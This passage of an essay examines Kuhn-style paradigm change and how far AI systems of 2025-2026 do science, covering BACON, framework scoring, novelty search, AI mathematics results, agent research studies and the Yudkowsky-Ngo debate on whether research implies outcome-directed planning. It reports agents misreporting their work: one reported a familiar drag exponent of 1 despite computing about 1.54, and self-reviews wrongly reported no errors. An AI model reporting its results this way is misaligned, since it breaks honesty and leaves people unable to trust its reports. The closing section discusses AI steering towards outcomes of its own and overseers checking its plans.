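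Bradshaw, Langley and Simon (1983) describe Kepler's discovery as pure induction in *Studying Scientific Discovery by Computer Simulation*, because he had no theory of what form the law should take. In an experiment reported in *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes*, 14 people received the planets' distances and periods but did not know what the numbers measured. Four found Kepler's law and a fifth came very close, using heuristics similar to those of the computer program BACON. Langley reports in *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3* that one version of the program also found Coulomb's law, Ohm's law and Galileo's law of the pendulum.

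BACON could even introduce quantities that were not in its data. If you mix equal masses of water at 20 and 80 degrees, the mixture settles at 50. If you replace the hot water with the same mass of mercury, it settles at about 22. In about 1760 the chemist Joseph Black explained results of this kind by giving each substance a specific heat, which measures how much heat it takes to warm a given mass by one degree. The final temperature is then

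*f* = (*c*₁*m*₁*t*₁ + *c*₂*m*₂*t*₂)/(*c*₁*m*₁ + *c*₂*m*₂)

where *c* is the specific heat of each substance, *m* its mass and *t* its starting temperature. If water's specific heat is 1, mercury's is about 0.033. Black worked from measurements that were 25 to 35 years old, which other people had failed to explain. Bradshaw and colleagues report that BACON reached the same formula. When the rule for water failed for mercury, the program attached a new number to each substance, and the numbers worked in every mixture. This is probably the best evidence for Simon's view, because inventing a concept such as specific heat looks much more like the work of a creative scientist than fitting a curve does.

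### What the programmers had already chosen

BACON started with a table of planets whose columns people had already chosen, and that choice depended on a good deal of astronomy. An astronomer who followed Ptolemy would not have included each planet's average distance from the sun, because in Ptolemy's system the planets do not go round the sun. Someone also had to leave out the planets' colours, sizes and brightness.

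In the 1990s David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter made this objection to Simon's approach in general. In *Artificial intelligence for science*, Ruairidh Battleday and Samuel Gershman extend it, using a program called STAHLp that was supposed to have rediscovered the role of oxygen. STAHLp started with two statements about mercury and its calx, a powder now called mercury oxide. The first came from the phlogiston theory and the second from Priestley's experiments:

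mercury = calx + phlogiston

calx = mercury + oxygen

If you use the first statement to replace "mercury" in the second, you get

calx = calx + phlogiston + oxygen

and if you then cancel the calx, nothing is left on one side. STAHLp treated any such equation as an error. It looked for the change to its starting statements that would disturb the fewest others, and added oxygen to the left side of the first one. Mercury now takes in oxygen when it turns into calx, as Lavoisier said it did, although phlogiston is still in the equation.

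Battleday and Gershman argue that chemists in the early 1770s faced a less tidy problem than the one STAHLp is given. In STAHLp a substance is only a name, and any name can go into an equation. The chemists thought that substances arose from mixtures of a few elements, such as earth, water and fire. They had to fit any new substance into that scheme, and Lavoisier still had to make air part of chemistry.

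The programmers also selected two facts from a large number that often conflicted. For example, much of the evidence on whether metals other than lead gained weight when heated was inconclusive or even negative. The rule against having nothing on one side of an equation only holds if matter cannot disappear, but many chemists believed a diamond could dissipate into nothing. Chemists did not routinely measure the air around their experiments, so their equations seldom balanced. Lavoisier had to change this practice before he could use a balanced equation as a test.

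The programmers had therefore chosen the variables, the data and the test of success with the answer in mind. This makes STAHLp a poor model of what Lavoisier did. It is less damaging to Simon's general claim, because choosing variables might also be a search that uses other heuristics. But neither BACON nor STAHLp is evidence for this, since people chose the variables for both programs.

### Ordinary problems also need formulating

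Battleday and Gershman call formulating a problem the "hard problem" of science. They divide it into deciding which phenomena a theory should explain and which constraints it should meet. The scientist has something to search for only after making these decisions, and she often has to go back and change the problem.

James Clerk Maxwell did this repeatedly in the 1860s. He started with only some of Michael Faraday's findings on electricity and magnetism, and modelled magnetism as vortices in a medium that filled space. But neighbouring vortices would rub against each other. This problem reminded him of the idle wheels that engineers put between gears, so he added small particles that did the same job. The particles also modelled electric current well, so he widened the problem to include currents, and later static electricity and light.

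Battleday and Gershman argue that normal scientists have to formulate problems as well as solve them, just as people like Maxwell and Lavoisier did. "Normal science isn't a catalog of optimization problems", they write, and they say most graduate students need two to five years before they can come up with meaningful and achievable problems in their field.

Predicting protein shapes is a good example of this kind of choice. Biologists had wanted to know how a chain of amino acids folds. The developers of AlphaFold2, the best-known program for the task, asked only what shape the chain ends up in, because there was plenty of data on that question. They chose a different problem without changing the paradigm. The choice made success possible, but it also meant that the program did not explain how the chain folds.

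If Battleday and Gershman are right, the more important division is between formulating problems and solving them, and normal scientists do both. This fits Kuhn's examples. Daniel Bernoulli had to see water leaving a tank as similar to a pendulum before he had anything to calculate. But normal scientists usually have much more to guide them in formulating a problem than Lavoisier had. They can model it on an exemplar and describe it with quantities that their colleagues already measure, while he had to start measuring something that most chemists ignored.

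### Scoring a framework

Kuhn also thought that choosing between paradigms works differently from choosing between theories within one. Henderson, Goodman and colleagues (2010), in *The Structure and Dynamics of Scientific Theories*, disagree. They treat a framework as a rule that generates specific theories and makes some of them more likely than others. Let *F* be a framework, *T* one of its theories and *D* the data (no longer a distance). The framework's score is

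P(*D*|*F*) = Σ P(*D*|*T*) P(*T*|*F*)

where P(*D*|*T*) is the probability that the theory gives to the data, P(*T*|*F*) is the probability that the framework gives to the theory, and the sum covers all the theories the framework generates. The data never test a framework directly. They test its theories, and the framework gets a kind of average of the results.

Mercury's orbit is a useful example, though some of the numbers here are made up. Newton's theory left 43 seconds of arc a century unexplained. Suppose a Newtonian can add unseen matter near the sun to account for any whole number of seconds from 1 to 100, all equally likely. Only one of these 100 theories predicts the data, so the probability of the data under his framework is 0.01. Under general relativity, which can't be adjusted this way and predicts 43, the probability of the data is 1. An astronomer who had thought Newton's framework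 50 times as likely as Einstein's should now think Einstein's twice as likely as Newton's.

A framework that could have explained almost anything therefore gets little credit for explaining what happened. With little data, the method can still favour the wrong framework. Henderson and colleagues took points from a cubic curve, added random errors, and compared a framework that builds curves from powers of *x* with one that builds them from waves. The wave framework scored higher when there were few points, but the power framework scored higher once there were more.

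They also describe a program that learned a framework before the details. It had data on 16 diseases and symptoms. After 20 examples it had inferred that the diseases caused the symptoms, although it could not yet tell which disease caused which symptom. This counts against the view that scientists must settle the specific theories before the framework.

Scores like these can only compare frameworks that somebody has already thought of. An astronomer in 1880 could not have scored general relativity. Henderson and colleagues partly overcome this limit, because a framework can generate theories that nobody has listed. Suppose that in a medical framework, behaviour causes diseases and diseases cause symptoms. Doctors notice that workers at a certain factory often have chest pain, and no known disease explains it. The framework does not allow work to cause pain directly, so it generates a theory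 in which the work causes a new disease and the disease causes the pain. Le Verrier did something similar when he proposed an additional planet in the solar system.

But adding a disease or a planet does not change the framework. The philosopher John Earman distinguishes weak revolutions, where the old scheme already allowed the new theory but nobody had stated it, from strong ones, where the possibility itself is new. Henderson and colleagues say that their method covers only weak revolutions, but they doubt that strong ones are common, because historical cases usually turn out to owe a lot to earlier frameworks. Planck, for example, borrowed from Boltzmann. Einstein also used existing mathematics, since Bernhard Riemann had described curved spaces in 1854, but for more than fifty years no one turned that mathematics into a successful theory of gravity. The scoring method explains why physicists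 were right to prefer general relativity once they had it and the data on Mercury, but not how Einstein came up with it.

### Searching without a goal

If inventing a framework is a kind of search, the searcher needs a way to choose which ideas to develop. An obvious one is to keep the ideas that seem to bring the goal closer. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) compared this approach with ignoring the goal altogether.

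The experiment used simulated robots in a maze. A small neural network steered each robot, and the computer kept making altered copies of the networks with the best scores. In one version, a robot scored well if it finished close to the exit. In another, called novelty search, it scored well if it finished far from where other robots had finished. In a third, the scores were random.

| | Score for nearness to the exit | Score for novelty | Random score |
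|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze: successful runs | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Medium maze: average number of trials needed | 56,334 | 18,274 | |
| Hard maze: successful runs | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard maze with two outer walls removed: successful runs | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | |

The hard maze has dead ends close to the exit. A robot in one of them scores high, and any copy that starts to back out scores lower, so a search guided by that score gets stuck. Novelty search leaves the dead end once enough robots have been there.

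Science has dead ends like this too. Asaph Hall's small change to Newton's law of gravity made the law fit Mercury's orbit. Judged on Mercury alone, it was a big improvement, but it was not a step towards general relativity. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* argues that the more ambitious a goal is, the less a measure of progress towards it helps the search.

There are several reasons not to treat the maze as a model of science, the first of which is in the last row of the table. With the walls removed, robots could wander into the empty space outside and always finish somewhere new without learning anything about the maze. Scientists are in a similar position, because they could measure endless trivial things for the first time.

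Lehman and Stanley also had to decide what counted as new. When they compared robots only by their distance from the exit, instead of by where they finished, novelty search solved the hard maze in just 11 of 40 runs. Its success depended on their formulating the problem well, as BACON's programmers had. Even with that formulation, successful runs on the hard maze took about 35,000 trials on average, far too many for most laboratory experiments.

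Scientists deal with the endless supply of trivial novelties partly by working on what interests them, but nobody knows how to turn that interest into a score. *Philosophy of Autonomous Science* (Krenn and Champion, 2026) describes a project in which more than 100 research group leaders have made over 4,000 judgements of how interesting computer-generated research ideas are. Krenn and Champion say they still cannot explain what makes an idea interesting.

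Lehman and Stanley suggest using novelty search to find a rough solution and then using the goal to refine it. They do not claim that novelty search is better in general. Their two-step approach is a little like Kuhn's sequence of a new paradigm followed by normal science.

### How much planning does invention need?

Novelty search does not involve outcome-directed planning, because the computer only records where each robot finished and does not predict where it will finish. The experiments therefore show that a search can reach a definite goal without planning for it, at least in a small enclosed world.

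Planning may also be of little help in inventing a paradigm. The LHC's managers could work backwards from the magnets they needed, but nobody could have done the same with general relativity before it existed. Simon and colleagues suggest that Darwin was looking for nothing more definite than a way to order the facts about species and fossils. They add that, according to some writers on scientific method, the more fundamental the work, the less clearly anyone can plan it. If so, changing a paradigm may take less outcome-directed planning than some normal science.

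A vague goal can still guide a plan. Einstein worked on gravity, with interruptions, from 1907 to 1915. He did not know what his equations would look like, but he knew some of the conditions they had to meet, such as giving nearly the same results as Newton's when gravity was weak. In 1912 he started to learn the mathematics of curved spaces because he expected to need it. This was outcome-directed planning, although he could describe the outcome only as a theory that met certain conditions.

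Inventing a paradigm can also take great persistence. Bradshaw and colleagues repeat Simon's earlier suggestion that creative thinking differs from other thinking in two ways: the problems are vague, and people keep working on them for a long time. Vague problems are hard to plan for, but someone who spends years on an unpopular idea seems to need a strong sense of purpose. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents drift, and he kept publishing new editions of his book, with more evidence, until 1929, the year before he died. Most geologists did not accept that continents move until the 1960s.

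Persistence does not require planning, though, since a program will continue a search for as long as someone leaves it running. Wegener needed a purpose partly because he could have done other things and had colleagues who thought he was wrong. Much of his effort also went into persuading those colleagues, which does require outcome-directed planning, but that came after he had the idea.

Coming up with a new paradigm therefore probably takes less planning than building a collider, but testing it and getting people to accept it can take a lot. Einstein developed general relativity mostly with pen and paper. To test its prediction that the sun bends starlight, British astronomers had to photograph stars near the sun during the eclipse of May 1919, from Brazil and an island off West Africa. They began planning the expeditions in 1917, during the First World War.

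## What kinds of research have AI systems done so far?

Einstein chose to work on gravity and decided which conditions a new theory had to meet. In most of the notable AI research of 2025 and 2026, people chose the problem and often supplied the test of success. The AI's contribution depends on how many of these decisions people had already made.

### Open problems with a firm test

The best results are in mathematics. In May 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its internal models had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, says the model used tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had thought to apply to the problem. Nine outside mathematicians helped check the result.

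In August OpenAI said that a model it called Astra had solved ten more open problems. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI announces its "next major model" Astra*, mathematicians had made no progress on any of them for at least a decade. OpenAI supplied proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out that a mathematician still has to confirm that each Lean statement matches the original problem, and that none of the ten results had been peer reviewed.

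In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that catalogues the problems, replied that GPT-5 had found solutions other people had already published.

eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* raised a different objection, that OpenAI admitted to failing on other major problems but did not say how many. Without that number, ten successes say little about how likely the model is to solve the next problem. Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks progress in AI, tried to fill this gap with a fixed list. Bloom picked 68 of the 652 unsolved problems on his site for their difficulty and interest, and each model got one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours.

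The first problem on Bloom's site gives an idea of what they are like. You choose *n* positive whole numbers so that no two different selections from them have the same sum. The powers of two work. With 1, 2, 4 and 8, for example, the 16 possible selections have 16 different sums. You can keep the largest number a little smaller by choosing 3, 5, 6 and 7, which also give 16 different sums. Erdős conjectured that there is a limit to this saving, so that for some fixed *c* above zero

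largest number ≥ *c* × 2ⁿ

for every such set.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reported that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the benchmark's 68 problems and that four other models solved none. When Epoch gave Astra larger budgets and more attempts, it solved five, including the first problem, where it disproved the conjecture in two of four attempts. The 172 attempts at other problems failed. The total cost was over $220,000.

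In October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released. By the end of that month, 17 of the 68 problems in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) had solutions, and Epoch credits OpenAI's release with solving many of them at once. Epoch ran the solutions from its own attempts through an independent proof checker. For OpenAI's solutions, it links to the Lean proofs and papers but does not say it checked them. Anyone can rerun a public Lean proof, so these are probably sound. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), many but not all of the manuscripts have Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the rest could contain errors.

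Writing a proof in Lean can take a lot of work. The disproof of the 1946 conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because the Lean proof had to include a derivation of a deep theorem that the prose proof could cite.

In Kuhn's terms, all of this is normal science. Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, counts it as the most autonomous kind of AI research so far, but notes that people still state the problem and supply a way to check the answer. Such work can still involve more than searching through permitted steps. A person or an AI system had to see that number theory could help with a problem about points in a plane, much as Planck saw that Boltzmann's treatment of gases could help with radiation.

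### Research that people direct

A research group also has to decide what to work on and when a result is good enough, and the evidence about how much of this AI can do comes mostly from the companies that sell it. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It said that people still set its research priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that took the agents four to eight hours.

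Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its own AI research and development its Claude models "lead" under human supervision. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it put the figure at 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. However, Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. An index that counts only tasks above some threshold can also rise sharply when many tasks cross the threshold at about the same time.

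Even if both companies measured accurately, an AI can lead a project without having chosen it. *Quo Vadis?* describes a division of labour in which the human scientist may do little more than define the objective, prompt the system and supervise it. Defining the objective can be a large part of the work, as it was for Lavoisier. Qi (2026), in *The Agentification of Scientific Research*, suggests that an AI becomes a collaborator when its contribution is comparable to a graduate student's. Until then, in his view, it mainly carries out or speeds up tasks that people have formulated.

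Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on something closer to ordinary research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 and let the agents decide how to answer them. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. A further run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol, a different company's model, had a similar outcome.

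There are only two cases, and people who have written their own paper on a question may judge another paper on it harshly. Still, the contrast with mathematics is striking, because the agents did well at work that a computer can test but failed where someone had to judge whether the research was worth accepting. Even in these cases, people had chosen the questions.

### Asking for relativity

Researchers could test whether an AI system can change a framework by hiding a known paradigm change from it. Jeannot proposes giving an AI all the scientific data available up to 1905 and seeing whether it can discover special relativity. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested a similar test with a 1911 cutoff for general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

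Both versions would leave the AI less to invent than it might seem. By 1904 Hendrik Lorentz had published equations relating the measurements of observers in relative motion, and special relativity kept these equations but changed what they meant. In 1907 Einstein proposed that the effects of gravity and acceleration are indistinguishable in a small enough region, which became the starting point of general relativity. A system trained on everything up to 1911 would already have that idea, along with Riemann's mathematics and the anomaly in Mercury's orbit. Developing general relativity from there would still be extraordinarily difficult, but Einstein would already have formulated part of the problem.

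Several groups have built language models for tests of this kind. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) presents TypewriterLM and compares it with others. TypewriterLM has 7.2 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns). The largest model in the comparison, talkie, has 13 billion and a cutoff at the end of 1930. *Introducing talkie* suggests testing whether such a model can arrive at later inventions, such as Alan Turing's 1936 account of computable numbers or the photocopying process Chester Carlson patented in 1942.

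GPT-1900, a model with 3.3 billion parameters, has come closest to an actual attempt at explaining observations that the physics of 1900 could not. These include black-body radiation and the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The developer trained the model on text from before 1900, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better answers, to improve its reasoning about these observations. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* reports a score of 0.58 for an intermediate version on the developer's own physics evaluation.

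This falls short of rediscovering quantum theory. The developer had selected the observations that turned out to matter, whereas a physicist in 1900 encountered them among many other unexplained results, most of which needed no new framework. The training also rewarded the model for finding fault with the old physics, an incentive Planck did not have.

If a small model trained on historical text failed to find relativity, that would not mean much either, because the model may be bad at physics in general. There is not enough old text to train a strong model. GPT-1900 learned from about 22 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), while Llama 3.1, an ordinary model from 2024, learned from about 15 trillion, nearly 700 times as many.

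### Worlds with other laws

Researchers can avoid the shortage of old text by giving a modern model a world whose laws nobody has published. In one of Zhang's three worlds, force equals mass times velocity instead of mass times acceleration, so a cart stops as soon as you stop pushing it. The second follows Aristotle's mechanics. The third, Decay World, has invented laws in four areas of physics.

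Zhang gave each model 10 to 12 observations in everyday language. The model had to work out rules that explained them, state the rules precisely, use them to predict new cases and then look for mistakes in its own work. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro together passed 6 of 15 runs in the first world, 6 of 15 in Aristotle's world and none of 15 in Decay World.

In Decay World, the models almost never got the direction of a change wrong, but they often got its size wrong because they reverted to the real laws of physics. In at least two-thirds of the runs that contained an earlier error, the model's review wrongly reported none. Other language models did most of the grading, however, and Zhang found that a model that graded reliably in one world did not necessarily do so in another.

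Chauhan (2026), in *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?*, made smaller changes to familiar laws and gave a Claude agent tables of measurements. One altered law has gravity fall off with distance to the power 2.3 instead of 2. For a nearly circular orbit and a force that falls off with distance to the power *p*, the point of closest approach moves forward on each orbit by

360° × (1/√(3 − *p*) − 1)

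When a force weakens as distance to the power *p*, an orbit's closest point stays fixed if *p* is 2 and moves about 70 degrees per orbit if *p* is 2.3. With the exponent that Asaph Hall suggested for Mercury, 2.00000016, it moves 43 seconds of arc a century. In one run, the agent noticed that the closest point was moving, so it rejected the inverse-square law and correctly put the exponent at about 2.30.

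The agent did less well with the other laws. The table covers the three for which Chauhan had completed all five altered runs.

| Law | Familiar exponent | True exponent | Predicted new data well | Found the true law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 1 | 1.3 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Gravity | 2 | 2.3 | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Drag | 1 | 1.6 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

In one drag run, the agent's analysis gave an exponent of about 1.54, but the agent reported the familiar value of 1, saying that this was simpler. Its predictions were still accurate enough to pass. In the gravity runs, the agent usually found the law but predicted badly, perhaps because tiny errors build up over many orbits.

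Only 22 of the 60 planned trials had a grade, and only two of those used the familiar laws. Two are too few to tell whether the altered laws were harder for the agent or whether it would have struggled with any law, so Chauhan does not claim that the agent could not give up what it had learned in training. A normal scientist would also usually prefer a familiar law to one that fits slightly better, and outside an invented world that choice would usually be right.

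### Evidence that agents ignore

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara et al., 2026) is the largest study of how AI agents treat evidence. It covers more than 25,000 agent runs on tasks in eight domains. Some tasks, such as setting up a molecular simulation, had a well-defined route to the answer, while others required the agent to form and test hypotheses. In one of these, the agent had to identify unknown metal ions in a simulated solution by adding chemicals and watching for colours and solids, with too little sample for redundant experiments.

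They then sorted the steps in a sample of the agents' written reasoning into types, such as stating a hypothesis, running a test or changing a belief, and recorded how the steps were connected.

| What the agents did | Share of runs analysed |
|---|---|
| Obtained evidence and went on without using it | 68% |
| Stated a hypothesis and did not test it | 53% |
| Never changed a belief | 71% |
| Changed a belief because evidence refuted it | 26% |
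| Used several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7% |

Agents ignored evidence somewhat less often when the task called for hypotheses, but still did so in 60% of those runs. Their results were also unreliable. On the two hardest chemical domains, the chance that an agent would succeed on every attempt fell below 5% after four to six attempts. An agent that succeeds about half the time would do roughly as badly over five attempts, since 0.5⁵ is about 3%.

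Ríos-García and colleagues also gave an agent the opening steps of a successful run. One or two steps improved its results on the well-defined tasks, but on the tasks that needed hypotheses it improved only when it received nearly the whole solution. Changing the software around the language model made little difference. It accounted for 1.5% of the variation that their statistical model explained, compared with 41.4% for the language model's reasoning ability.

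A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, sorted the runs. It agreed with human experts about 96% of the time on a sample of 25 runs, so relying on it is probably not a serious weakness. The interpretation is less certain, because some of the 71% may have had a correct first hypothesis and no reason to change it. The study also did not test human scientists on the same tasks. The molecular biologists whom Fugelsang, Stein and colleagues followed also did not pursue some surprises, but they usually took a surprise seriously once it recurred, which these agents often failed to do.

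The models are also old by the standards of late 2026. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the other two from 2025. *EurekaBench* (October 2026) finds a related weakness in a different kind of test, in which agents run long series of experiments to find the mechanism behind an observation, such as the way an ice shelf flows. The agents beat human scientists at predicting the data but fell well short of them at drawing scientific insights from the mechanisms they proposed. They also tended to focus too narrowly on accuracy, which a wrong theory can achieve too, as Ptolemy's astronomy did.

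### Something missing, or too early to tell?

Some researchers think these failures show that AI lacks something that paradigm change requires. In a 1952 letter, Einstein drew a diagram of how theories arise, with experience at the bottom and axioms at the top. He said no logical path leads from experience to the axioms, so the scientist has to jump. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) cites Zahavy's essay *LLMs Can't Jump*, which argues that language models are already strong at induction but not at this jump.

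Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, sort discoveries in physics into three classes: new solutions or capabilities, new equations or laws, and new mathematical frameworks. They give AI examples of the first two but put a question mark for the third, where their human examples include calculus. They think AI systems most lack the ability to ask the right questions and to find principles that could guide a new theory.

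Qi argues that original discovery needs continuous learning and diverse ideas. The argument for diversity resembles Kuhn's view that a field benefits when its members disagree about which anomalies are serious. Copies of one model might all treat the same anomaly as unimportant.

The other reading is that AI research has only just begun, and that hardly anyone has asked a system to change a framework. Shalyt and colleagues attribute the recent emphasis on prediction to human incentives and practical choices, not to a law of AI research. Developers have given their systems problems with checkable answers, so it makes sense that the successes are of that kind. On Epoch's list, the number of problems with solutions rose from 5 to 17 in about two months.

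Human scientists also rarely produce paradigm changes. Suppose they produce one for every million person-years of research. Equally capable AI systems that had done the equivalent of 100,000 person-years would have about a 10% chance of having produced one. Nobody knows the real figures, but we would expect AI systems to go some time without producing a paradigm change even if they had every ability they needed.

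The evidence does not settle the matter. Ignoring results and reverting to familiar laws would also harm normal science, so these failures do not suggest that paradigm change requires an ability that normal science does not. They may also diminish as models improve. But the fast progress in mathematics is weak evidence about frameworks, because it comes from problems whose answers a computer can check immediately, which lets developers train a system on millions of such checks. No comparable test exists for whether a question is worth asking or a framework worth adopting, and Kirgis and colleagues found the agents weakest where they had to satisfy that kind of judgement.

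### What would count as a paradigm change by AI

An AI system's work would count as a paradigm change only if it altered the concepts, methods or standards that a scientific community uses. A more accurate predictor would not be enough. Shalyt and colleagues point out that a system which only turns inputs into outputs has no theory that could enter a crisis, so its developers can only adjust it again. The system would also have to find for itself which assumption to give up. If a physicist told it to stop assuming that all observers agree about time, and it then derived special relativity, the physicist would deserve most of the credit.

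How an AI system reached a result would in one respect be easier to establish than how a person did. Historians still argue about what Planck meant by his energy elements, but a developer can keep every prompt and every step a system writes down. Epoch already publishes full records for some of its Erdős solutions. Such a record would show what people had suggested, although a model's written reasoning may not match how it reached its answer.

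It takes much longer to find out whether a community will adopt the new framework. This took about eleven years for Planck's formula and about fifty for continental drift. If an AI system had proposed an equally important idea in 2026, few people would know that yet. An early sign would be experiments confirming a prediction that the old framework could not make. Another would be specialists starting to use the idea to set their own puzzles.

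Kuhn also allowed for revolutions in communities of fewer than twenty-five people, and one of those could come sooner. The disproof of Erdős's 1946 conjecture overturned a belief experts had held for decades, but it did not change the rules of proof or the concepts of geometry, so it was a surprising result within normal science. If mathematicians who study such problems start routinely using number theory and train their students to do so, historians might reasonably call that shift a small paradigm change.

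Recognition could be slower still if people cannot follow the new ideas. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) warns that someone will have to express machine discoveries in terms that human scientists can understand and value. Shalyt and colleagues suggest that AI systems might invent mathematics that they can share with one another but not explain to us. Scientists might then use the results for years without knowing whether their framework had changed.

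## Would AI confined to normal science still plan towards outcomes?

Most of the notable AI research up to late 2026 was normal science, and developers could try to keep it that way. This restriction would rule out changes of framework, but the AI might still plan towards outcomes. When Yudkowsky and Ngo argued about a similar question in 2021, Ngo hoped that AI could solve intellectual problems without trying to achieve outcomes in the world. Yudkowsky thought that solving such problems has far more in common with trying to achieve outcomes than most people expect.

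The argument that even normal science would bring such planning with it has four premises:

1. Normal science includes choosing experiments.
2. Choosing an experiment means searching through possible actions for one with the right consequences.
3. A system that searches well enough for hard research can also search well in other domains.
4. A system with this ability will steer towards outcomes of its own.

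Yudkowsky defended something close to each of these steps, though he did not set the argument out in this form and was mainly concerned with AI powerful enough to change the course of history.

### From theorems to experiments

Yudkowsky thought the least dangerous kind of research was proving theorems that a computer can check. A system might become superhuman at this, he thought, by learning an enormous number of shallow patterns and searching very deeply, without becoming much of an agent. He pointed out that mathematicians have goals, since they prove small results to prove larger ones, but those goals need not concern anything outside mathematics.

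He gave three reasons why science is different. People have to understand and judge a scientific result, whereas a computer can check a proof. Scientists form hypotheses about the real world, so an AI scientist has to model that world. And on many views of science, an AI scientist has to design experiments, which means looking for a setup whose results will depend on which hypothesis is true.

Yudkowsky accepted that an AI system analysing results from a collider it had neither built nor run would lack an important part of active science. He called such work "more dangerous than math but maybe less dangerous than active science". Ngo thought that modelling the world was a matter of degree, and that a file of results from the Large Hadron Collider was very different from what you see and hear through a body you control.

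AI agents can now do much of this intermediate work. In *Agentic AI – Physicist Collaboration in Experimental Particle Physics* (2026), a physicist set the objective and an agent analysed archived collision data from LEP, the LHC's predecessor. They measured thrust, which is 1 when a collision's particles fly out along a single line and ½ when they fly out evenly in all directions.

Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics*, left much more to the agents, giving them a short objective such as measuring how often collisions produce a certain kind of event. The agents decided which collisions to keep, how to estimate the background from other processes, which uncertainties to include and which statistics to use. Other agents reviewed each stage. A person had to approve the work only once, before the agents applied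 the finished method to the real data. One resulting measurement, a map of how sprays of particles branch, was the first of its kind with LEP data, as far as the physicists know.

Moreno and colleagues present most of these analyses as demonstrations and say physicists must check any result before it counts as science. They also mention a benchmark on which no agent reliably beat a physicist working with an agent. *Towards AI-Agent-Accelerated Research in High-Energy Physics* (2026) adds that earlier studies of scientific agents did not establish how reliably an agent can rebuild and extend a complete collider analysis.

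These agents do plan towards outcomes. They choose one way of selecting collisions over another because they expect it to give a better measurement. But their plans need to cover only data files, programs and the reviewers' standards, because other people planned the collider decades earlier. Many scientists have worked in a similar way. Kepler used Tycho Brahe's observations, and Le Verrier calculated where Neptune should be and left Galle to search for it.

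Someone in a field of science therefore has to choose its experiments, but not every scientist does, and a developer could leave that choice to people. The AI system could then answer only questions that existing data can answer. For example, it could not have found the Higgs boson in LEP's archive, because LEP's collisions did not have enough energy to show it.

### Choosing an experiment by information

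Followers of the caloric theory of heat had two explanations for why a gas heats up when compressed. Suppose a physicist thinks them equally likely and has time for one of two experiments. The first experiment points to the right explanation 90% of the time, and the second only 60%.

Information theory measures her uncertainty in bits. A choice between two equally likely possibilities is one bit. An experiment that is right with probability *r*, whichever explanation is true, removes on average

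1 + *r* log₂ *r* + (1 − *r*) log₂(1 − *r*)

bits. This is about 0.53 when *r* is 0.9 and about 0.03 when *r* is 0.6, so the better experiment yields about 18 times as much information. She would have to do the weaker experiment about 40 times, and go by the majority of the results, to be right 90% of the time.

To make this choice, she predicts what each experiment could show and picks the one with the best expected result. She is searching over actions based on their consequences, as the argument claims, but the consequence she cares about is a change in what she knows. A program could make the same choice from a list of experiments and the probability of each result, without representing anything beyond the apparatus. It would be planning over a narrow domain, as a chess program does.

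Scientists don't always choose experiments this way. Someone may repeat a kind of experiment that has worked on similar problems, much as Johnny calls a bird a swan. Ngo suggested that discovery might depend on flashes of insight, which a system could produce by matching patterns without much connection to their effects in the world. Yudkowsky rejected this because he thought flashes of insight come to people who have learned where to look from past successes and failures. He gave the example of a cat, whose learned responses all help it to catch mice because earlier failures changed the responses that didn't.

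Habits like these can produce good results without forecasting, as novelty search did in the maze, at least until conditions change. A system facing unfamiliar equipment or a surprising result would probably do better if it could predict where each option would lead.

### Sequences, budgets and setbacks

Now suppose only the weaker experiment is available, but calibrating the thermometer first would make the experiment right 90% of the time. Calibration alone yields no information about caloric. A program that always took the most informative next step would therefore run the weak experiment twice and gain about 0.06 bits, whereas one that planned two steps ahead would calibrate the thermometer, then run the experiment, and gain 0.53 bits.

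Looking further ahead soon takes a lot of computation. Suppose there are ten possible experiments, each with two possible results, and the program has to produce a complete plan for five steps. The plan must specify a first experiment, then one for each result, then one for each pair of results, and so on, which makes 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 choices. With ten options for each choice, there are 10³¹ possible plans.

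Barnett and Gillen saw the same problem with storing a response to every obstacle. Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares gave another reason not to expect a complete plan in biology. He argued that a surprising result may force a reasoner to rethink its concepts, so it has to keep reasoning as results come in. A developer who wanted to check an AI system's full plan before anyone acted on it would therefore often get only the beginning of one.

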